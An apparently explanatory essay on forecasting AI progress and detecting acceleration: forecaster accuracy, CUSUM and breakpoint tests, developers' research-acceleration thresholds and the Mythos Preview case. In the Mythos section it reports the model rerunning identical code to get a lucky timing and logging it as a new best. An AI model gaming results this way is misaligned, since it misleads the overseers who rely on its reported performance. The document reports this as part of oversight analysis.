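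The 2026 benchmark forecasts that have a result so far were too low. In spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

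The forecasters started from an out-of-date number, which is why the result looks like seven months' progress in under three weeks. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the ability existed before the survey began, but METR's published figure did not yet reflect it.

The same panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carried a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance were the same each year for fifteen years, it would be about 6% a year. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI solved one by the end of November, which was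 a surprise of 4.3 bits relative to the 5% forecast.

Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An overseer who averages the ends of everyone's intervals leaves out the disagreement. To include it, the overseer has to make the combined interval about 1.4 (√2) times as wide, which in the worked example would raise the chance of a score of 60 or more from 1.4% to 6%.

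### Mostly too slow, with exceptions

Most of these errors are underestimates. The benchmark forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023 were also too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, and that superforecasters were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the previous 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters again predicted the slowest progress, along with the public, while AI experts did somewhat better.

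General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because the same kinds of people were too optimistic about green hydrogen in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

People who expected very fast progress have sometimes overestimated it. Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of rapid AI progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and revised that to about 75% in July. The AI Digest's forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

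An overseer should therefore correct a forecast for the past bias of the group that made it. In the worked example, suppose three-quarters of the misses were results above the interval. There is then a 30% chance of a score over 55 and a 10% chance of one under 30. A normal curve fitted to those two points has a median near 48 and gives a 19% chance of reaching 60, or 2.4 bits of surprise. This correction would be wrong for a group that had predicted faster progress than occurred.

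Counting each miss separately also overstates the evidence for a lasting bias. If AI improves faster than expected for one reason, forecasts for mathematics, reading and general knowledge will all be too low. The four misses from 2022 may therefore be closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on general questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

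| Tournament | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026). The two teams' scores differed by 0.26 points, which is far too little to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

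People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. In September an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The contest has only about fifty questions per season, so luck strongly affects who comes first.

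In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark, although its human forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objected that forecasters could see a prediction market's price on about half of the questions. Without the price, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5, compared with 50 for answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have got by repeating the price. Those models lacked the search tools that the best systems use, but the objection matters to an overseer because an obscure hacking test won't have a market price for forecasters to use.

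The great advantage of AI forecasters is cost. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An overseer could ask several AI systems about hundreds of tests every night, and so always have a forecast from the day before an announcement. Software can also write the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,499 questions and decided the outcomes itself. An expert who checked 100 of the decisions found four mistakes.

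However, success at predicting elections may not carry over to AI progress, which AI forecasters have underestimated along with everyone else. Part of the reason may be the kind of instruction Metaculus gives its own bots, which is to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice suits most political events but not a benchmark whose best score has doubled in a year. An overseer should score AI forecasters separately on AI questions and correct their forecasts accordingly. It is sensible to combine a few strong systems but not to add weak ones, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in Wilson's results.

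### Writing questions that resist hype

"Will AI be able to hack critical systems next year?" is a poor forecasting question because a company's launch post could seem to answer it. A better question is "What share of tasks in version 2 of this test will the best model released by June 30, 2027 complete in the AI Security Institute's standard harness, with one attempt and $500 per task, according to results published by September 30?"

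The question names an outside tester to avoid the kind of confusion that arose over o3. The AI Digest's survey gave forecasters OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 as a starting point but determined the final result with Epoch AI's tests, which often give somewhat lower scores. The median forecast was too low before the o3 announcement and slightly too high after it, so some forecasters probably gave OpenAI's number too much weight.

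Company risk ratings are also an unreliable basis for forecasting questions. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question was never resolved.

Fixing the benchmark version and the harness keeps the test the same until the deadline. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast year. The RE-Bench result for that year was based on a Gemini model and five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. Question writers should therefore specify how a question will be resolved if nobody tests the best model. On Cybench, some people forecast low scores because they expected companies not to publish high ones. They were partly predicting what companies would publish, which an overseer should ask about separately.

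Forecasting a score for a fixed date can also mix up a model's ability with its release schedule. If a company launches a model in May when forecasters expected September, the score in June will look surprisingly high even if the model is exactly as good as expected. A conditional question avoids this: "If this company releases a new flagship model by June 30, what will it score?" Forecasters then predict the score separately from the chance of a release, and the question is void if the company doesn't release one by that date.

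Answers to conditional questions are easy to misread when used to compare policies because, as Alexander points out, they don't measure cause and effect. If governments impose safeguards mainly when models become dangerous, forecasters may correctly predict more attacks with safeguards than without them, even if the safeguards prevent attacks. AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

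Questions that experts settle by vote need care. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has forecast whether most of its own members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which isn't quite the same as forecasting its arrival. After the panel's launch, critics found an error in how the institute had handled this kind of framing on another question, and the institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

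Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, gives an example of a usable forecast record in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It lists dated expert and AI forecasts side by side and leaves cancelled questions visible so that nobody can quietly drop a failed forecast.

### Weak and manipulated forecasts

A specialised test may attract few forecasters. Only 15 people had answered the Olympiad question, and a site's combined forecast can make so small a sample look more authoritative than it is. But a small group is enough if its members are good forecasters. Metaculus uses ten professionals, and in the 2022 tournament the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. An overseer can pay a small panel to answer the most important questions and use AI forecasts for the rest.

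Leaks can make a result look unsurprising when it is announced. Employees may know the result weeks before the launch, and if they bet on it or talk, forecasts will rise. Official warnings have the same effect. A forecast made the day before GPT-6 Astra's release would have taken OpenAI's August warning into account. The remedy is to compare the result with forecasts from before the leak or warning as well. A sudden rise in forecasts with no public explanation is also a good reason to ask the developer what it has found.

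If a forecast can trigger expensive safeguards, some people will want to manipulate it. A company might want it lower, and a rival or a campaigner might want it higher. Scoring rules do little to deter this. In the earlier example, claiming 10% instead of an honest 30% worsened the expected Brier score by only 0.04, a trivial penalty compared with the cost of delaying a product. Thinly traded markets are especially vulnerable because a small bet can move the price. A paid panel is safer if its members have no stake in the companies, forecast privately and have their answers combined by the median. One dishonest member can't move the median past the next person's forecast. Even so, an overseer would do better to use forecasts to decide when to test a model than to impose safeguards based on a forecast alone.

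The hardest objection is that a missed forecast may show only that the forecasters were wrong. In the worked example, suppose the benchmark's best score had been 10 two years earlier and 35 a year earlier. A straight line through those points gives 60, which was the result. The result could then carry six bits of surprise without being above the trend, because the forecasters had expected progress to slow down. The 2022 tournament suggests this danger is real, since individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. An overseer should therefore record such an extrapolation alongside every human or AI forecast, although choosing the right trend to extend is harder than drawing a line through two points. If a result is far above both the forecast and the extrapolation, poor forecasting is a less likely explanation, but the overseer still has to rule out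 a flawed test.

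## Detecting a change in the pace of progress

Extending a trend works well until the pace changes. After that, anyone still using the old trend will be repeatedly surprised by new results. In the made-up series of quarterly scores near the start, an overseer had to wait two quarters to tell a small step from a steeper trend. Some policies set a threshold for the speed of AI progress, so somebody has to decide when a few fast quarters mean the pace has changed. That decision requires a long run of comparable scores and a rule, chosen beforehand, for how far they must depart from the old trend.

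### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can supply those scores for long. GPT-2 would get 0% on FrontierMath, and so would its much weaker predecessor, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it. (The researchers worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work.) For each pair of a model and a benchmark, they assume that

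score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. Every AI model has one capability number, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means that the tasks are all about equally hard, so scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

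A computer then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the published scores. This lets the index compare models that have few tests in common. Suppose an old and a new model have taken these tests:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 88% | 50% | – |
| New model | – | 88% | 50% |

Suppose every slope is 2 and the easy test's difficulty is 0. A score of 88% puts a model 1 unit above a test's difficulty, because σ(2 × 1) ≈ 0.88. The old model scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 1. It scored 50% on the middle test, so that test's difficulty is also 1. The new model scored 88% on the middle test, so its capability is 2. It scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. All five numbers are now on one scale, although the middle test is the only one both models took.

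With so little overlap, a small error in one score can distort the estimate. If the new model had scored 93% on the middle test, its estimated capability would be 2.3. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so an error of five percentage points on one benchmark could look like half a year's progress. With more overlap, such errors tend to cancel out. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and dropped any model with results on three or fewer. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

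The estimated pace doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues left out random subsets, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. They also looked for signs that companies train models to do well on the benchmarks they report in announcements, by comparing those benchmarks with unreported ones. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to about eleven weeks' progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

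A single capability index hides specialisation. Claude models did better on coding, and worse on recognising places from images, than their overall capability predicted. If a model improved only at hacking, its score on the index might barely change, so an overseer can't use the index in place of a hacking test.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

To detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. They used a computer to find the date that gives the best fit, and counted the change as an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one.

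They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. A typical simulation had 60 models a year, each scored on a quarter of the benchmarks with some random error. When every model began to improve twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate level of noise. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, the method took about as long to detect an eightfold speed-up as a doubling.

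The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace hadn't changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. One likely reason is that the method searches for a breakpoint and can put it just before a lucky run of results, much as a developer can publish the luckiest of 20 variants.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such situations, it would correctly raise 10 alarms and falsely raise about 34 in the other 90, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, fewer than half would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems right, but an alarm would be a poor reason to stop a company's research.

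On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, 1.95 times as fast. This was just under the limit of 2, so the rule as written would not have been triggered. The break is probably still real, since METR's time horizons point to a similar change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, or 1.75 times as fast. But the data are much too noisy to distinguish 1.95 from 2, and a policy that required action at exactly 2 would have depended on that difference.

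### A test that runs continuously

Ho and colleagues called their method ad hoc and suggested that sequential testing might give fewer false alarms. A sequential test is one designed for data that keep arriving, so that checking again every month doesn't quietly add to the chance of a false alarm. A well-known example is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which factories use to notice when a machine starts to drift. After each new result, the overseer updates a running total:

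Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is how far the latest gain exceeded the gain expected from the old trend, measured in standard deviations. The allowance k is usually half the change the overseer wants to detect. The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a limit, h. Repeated small excesses add up, while ordinary results bring the total back down. Because the total can't fall below zero, a slow year doesn't delay the alarm when progress later speeds up.

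The earlier series of quarterly scores shows how this works. The old trend was 2 points a quarter, and the overseer wants to notice a rise to 4, so the allowance is 1 point. (The series has no random noise, so the total here is in points.) Each quarter adds the gain minus 3:

| Quarter | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
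| Running total | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With a limit of 3.5, a one-off step sets off the alarm in quarter 5. With a limit of 4.5, the alarm sounds in quarter 10, the third quarter of the faster pace. Starting from zero, the total would have taken five quarters at that pace to pass 4.5, but part of the step was still in the total when the pace rose. An overseer who cares only about lasting changes can cap the amount that any one quarter adds.

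With a higher limit, there are fewer false alarms, but it takes longer to detect a real change. The next table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors. It assumes that k is 0.5 and that the faster pace adds one standard deviation to each result.

| Alarm limit h | Average number of checks between false alarms | Average number of checks to notice the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
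| 2 | 39 | 4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |

With monthly checks, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about once in ten years and detects a real change after about six months. Raising the limit by 1 adds two months to the delay and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. Halving the noise helps much more. With k adjusted to match, a limit of 2 would then detect the change in under three months and give a false alarm less than once in 20 years.

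Real scores don't meet the approximation's assumptions. New models arrive irregularly, and an overestimate of one model's score makes the next model's gain look too small. An overseer should therefore choose the limit by simulating data like their own, as Ho and colleagues did for the breakpoint method.

The baseline also has to stay fixed unless the test itself changes. An overseer who refits the expected pace every month will gradually absorb an acceleration into the trend and may never raise an alarm. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, reports that METR's estimate of the pace of progress rose sharply in early 2026, when METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. It puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Anyone who compared scores on the revised tasks with the old baseline would have mistaken some of the revision's effect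 for faster progress.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date.

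A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if its bends only reflect noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted results that hadn't been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured the errors over the following six months, then added one more result to the fitting data and repeated the process.

Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. On those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

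Several other curves fit almost as well as the two lines, so the data can't show whether the pace is still rising. That is a serious gap for planning, because two lines imply a faster but steady pace from now on, while an exponential implies that every year will be faster than the last.

Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but Ho and colleagues dated the bend to April of that year. The shape of their curve may explain the difference, because it consists of two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden step. Suppose reasoning models brought a step worth six months of progress at the old pace, after which the pace doubled. If you extend the new line backwards, it meets the old one six months before the step, in March 2024. An overseer looking for the cause of a bend should therefore consider the months after the estimated date as well as those before it.

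More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 1 point every month, and the company releases a model every six months. The best public score is 3 points behind the internal one on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. From one year to the next, the average public score rises by 14.5 points instead of 12, though the research is no faster. More releases also make it more likely that one sets a record by luck. To allow for this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with a line drawn between successive records instead of a staircase, and the main conclusions held.

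The acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. Three of Epoch AI's measures rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. WeirdML also involves programming, but a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained for those conditions. Epoch AI suggests this as one reason progress on WeirdML kept a steady pace. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

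The ECI's speed-up is therefore weak evidence of how fast models are improving at tasks such as advising someone in a biology laboratory, and uplift trials are too rare to show a trend of their own.

### Have real discoveries accelerated?

If AI research tools are as good as their benchmark scores suggest, people should be making discoveries faster. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted the rate of discovery in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and marked January 2026 as the date when AI might have begun to show an effect. Using one date for every series kept them from choosing whichever date showed the largest change in each, though they judged the slopes by eye. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and the researchers expected some mistakes to remain.

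The clearest acceleration was in security flaws:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| curl | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times |

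AI found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, and 15 of the 36 in curl showed some sign of AI use. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's did, so either many finders didn't mention their tools or something else caused much of the rise. For the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 10% more flaws that attackers are known to exploit than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws rose 45%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap could still close.

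In mathematics the evidence was weaker. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers doesn't measure their quality. Lists of open problems are a better guide. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of the problems on a list of 100 by Ben Green, a little under two a year. After Green revised the list in December 2025, people and AI systems solved two more problems and half of another. Even if we count the half-solved problem as solved, the chance of at least three solutions by mid-August at the old rate is about 11%. METR was right to call this weak evidence, but it is already out of date because of the proofs that AI produced in October and November.

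The most surprising results came from the third group, in which METR followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including a chess program, a text-compression prize and contests to train small neural networks quickly. None showed a clear acceleration. AI had contributed five records to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they made up a fairly small share of the total improvement. The chess program Stockfish was gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had for more than a decade.

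METR offered several explanations for the differences: companies have spent enormous sums searching for security flaws, AI may suit some problems better than others, and progress is harder to record in some fields. Secrecy could also hide a speed-up, because better training algorithms are the discoveries most likely to make AI progress faster, and a company has good reason to keep them private. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026 than it did before. METR's result is therefore good evidence that public algorithm research hadn't accelerated by August, but poor evidence about research inside AI companies.

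### Thresholds for the speed of progress

The three developers compared earlier all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anterola and colleagues quote the wording from Anthropic's policy of April 2026, Google's of September 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025:

| Developer | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", provided it is plausible that automated research is substantially responsible |
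| Google | use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| OpenAI | a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up "sustainably for several months" |

Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't be enough to double the pace, because research also depends on computing power, and easy discoveries run out.

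Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's threshold, a year at double speed, produces one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for "several months". If that means three months, it produces 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than usual. The two thresholds differ in how concentrated the progress must be. Google's wording is loose enough to fit either.

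Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold, under which a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The test uses the ECI:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / time between the two models

The threshold is met if this rate is at least five times the company's baseline rate and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline comes from a fixed period, such as 2024.

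The three-month minimum guards against comparisons over very short periods, which can be misleading. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month's progress in efficiency and extending it over a year would give a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

A developer could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release, since the formula uses public release dates. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date a model became available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may have to establish that date.

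### Did Claude Mythos Preview double the pace?

Anterola and colleagues applied their test to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos scored 161. The previous flagship, Opus 4.6, had come out only two months earlier, so they went back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

For the baseline they used Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 357 days apart:

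(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

The ratio for Mythos is 2.66, well below the proposed limit of 5. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that limit. Measured from Opus 4.6, without the three-month minimum, the ratio is 3.29.

Both ratios are above 2, the speed-up in Anthropic's policy. Even if each of the four scores was misread from the chart by up to 1 point, the ratio would still be between 2.1 and 3.4. However, the calculation covers only about four months, and Anthropic's definition is two years' progress in one. Anthropic would have needed a score of about 178 by late November 2026 to complete a full year at double speed.

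In the card, Anthropic did its own calculation based on the method of Ho and colleagues. Its version of the index combines about 300 models with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos, and the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. Mythos's score was especially uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of doubt.

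According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outside estimates placed Mythos on the public index's existing trend. Those estimates converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so they aren't a second measurement that contradicts Anthropic's. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index has more tests of coding and of work by AI agents, while mathematics counts for more in the public one. If so, Anthropic's index is more relevant to a threshold about automated research.

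Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold. The main reason was that staff had used the model heavily and it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, Mythos reran identical code dozens of times to get a lucky timing and recorded it as a new best.

The card also gives four reasons why the steeper slope didn't mean that AI had doubled the pace. First, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the main advances, who said AI hadn't helped much. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic shared the details only with selected reviewers. Second, the slope reflects help from the models that existed while Anthropic was building Mythos, so it can't show what Mythos itself will contribute. That is true but hardly reassuring, since a better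 model will presumably help more. Third, when Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos had made major research contributions by itself, they turned out to be overstated.

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, and that doubling it would take about a 40-fold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that, under a public model by the AI Futures Project, doubling progress seems to require only about an eightfold gain, and asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

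Suppose the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of research labour. If doubling the pace takes 40 times the labour, then four times the labour speeds progress up by a factor of 1.3. If doubling it takes eight times the labour, the factor is 1.6. Mythos doesn't reach a factor of 2 on either assumption, but on the second, one more doubling of productivity would be enough.

The survey figure is itself doubtful, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates 1.6-fold, which Todd thinks would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times. METR's *Notes* list a higher estimate by Thomas Kwa, who argued in July that Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code merged per day implies that its researchers were more than twice as productive.

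I find Anthropic's conclusion reasonable for April, but the threshold's wording made that conclusion easier to reach. The card applied version 3.1 of the company's policy, whose test was whether progress had dramatically accelerated because of automated research. Version 3.2, dated the same month, requires only that such a cause be "plausible" and also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. Interviews may persuade an overseer that people made the main advances, but they can less easily show that a large contribution from AI is implausible. Anthropic itself reported being moderately less confident that the threshold was still out of reach.

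Nobody could tell in April whether Mythos was a one-off step or the start of a steeper trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online article, raised the possibility that faster progress would continue. Anthropic calculated that Mythos was 5.8 points above the company's previous trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above that trend. This was only weak evidence that Mythos was a one-off, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos and so showed little about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

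The September models were a better test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an online commentary, reports that the new model's score on Anthropic's index was right on the "Mythos-era trend". This suggests that the faster pace had lasted for about five months. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models described their effect on the company's research as "in line with current trends" and still rated the risk as low. If the current trend is already the steeper one, a model can match it while progress remains much faster than the baseline. An overseer who read that phrase should have asked which years the trend covered.

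A breakpoint or CUSUM test can't settle whether Anthropic was right to say in its November prospectus that it had met the threshold. That statement relied partly on expected progress, and both tests use only the scores of existing models.

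## Weighing rival explanations with the methods of intelligence analysis

A breakpoint test may show that progress has sped up, but it can't show why. The cause matters because a doubled pace meets Anthropic's threshold only if automated research is a plausible cause. It also affects what an overseer should expect next. Progress should soon slow down if a company has just worked through a backlog of old ideas, but it could speed up again if AI is now helping to build better AI.

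Intelligence agencies often have to choose between explanations using incomplete evidence, some of it from people with a stake in the answer. Overseers can borrow several of their methods, although experiments suggest that the best-known one doesn't deserve its reputation.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, whose codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She called evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". There were plenty of signals. In September, for example, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of the harbour. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and a lot of evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan also carried out. The Army's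 commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage by parking his aircraft close together, which made them easy to bomb.

Wohlstetter argued that signals are much easier to pick out once you know what happened. For example, in about March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In November, OpenAI published figures showing a sudden improvement that began around the time of his remark, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed to the remark as part of the explanation. The remark looks significant now, but in March it was one of many enthusiastic statements by technology executives. To judge how much weight to give such a remark, an overseer needs to know how often similar ones were not followed by real improvements.

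### Grading the source and the report separately

NATO armies grade intelligence reports with a letter and a number. The letter describes the source's record, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F if nobody can judge. The number describes the particular report, from 1 for a claim that other sources have confirmed to 5 for an improbable one, with 6 if nobody can judge. The grades are separate because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. People struggle to grade the two independently, and US Army researchers found in 1968 that most reports received matching grades such as B2 or C3.

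The distinction is still useful for company announcements. An AI developer knows more about its models than anyone else, but that doesn't make a particular score credible. OpenAI was well informed when it reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, but no outsider could confirm the result. Ten news sites repeating a figure from a launch post don't confirm it either, because they all rely on the same source.

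### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, thought analysts tended to settle on a favourite explanation early and then collect evidence that fitted it. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and every important piece of evidence in a table, then assesses how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

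Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well doesn't help an analyst choose between them. Heuer's example is a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The analyst drops such evidence and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and writes down what future events would change it.

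Probability theory gives a more exact version of the same idea. For two explanations, A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true / chance of the evidence if B is true)

If a piece of evidence has a 60% chance of appearing under explanation A and a 20% chance under explanation B, it triples the odds of A relative to B. Even impressive-looking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if it has a 90% chance of appearing under both.

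### Does Heuer's method work?

Intelligence agencies taught the method for years before anyone tested it properly. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) reports an early experiment in which the method reduced people's bias towards the explanation they already favoured, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis.

Later results were worse. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who hadn't. The trained group was better at recognising which information was useful but judged probabilities slightly less accurately. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported in 2019 that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the method might make their judgments less consistent. In her 2019 experiments, Martha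 Whitesmith found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

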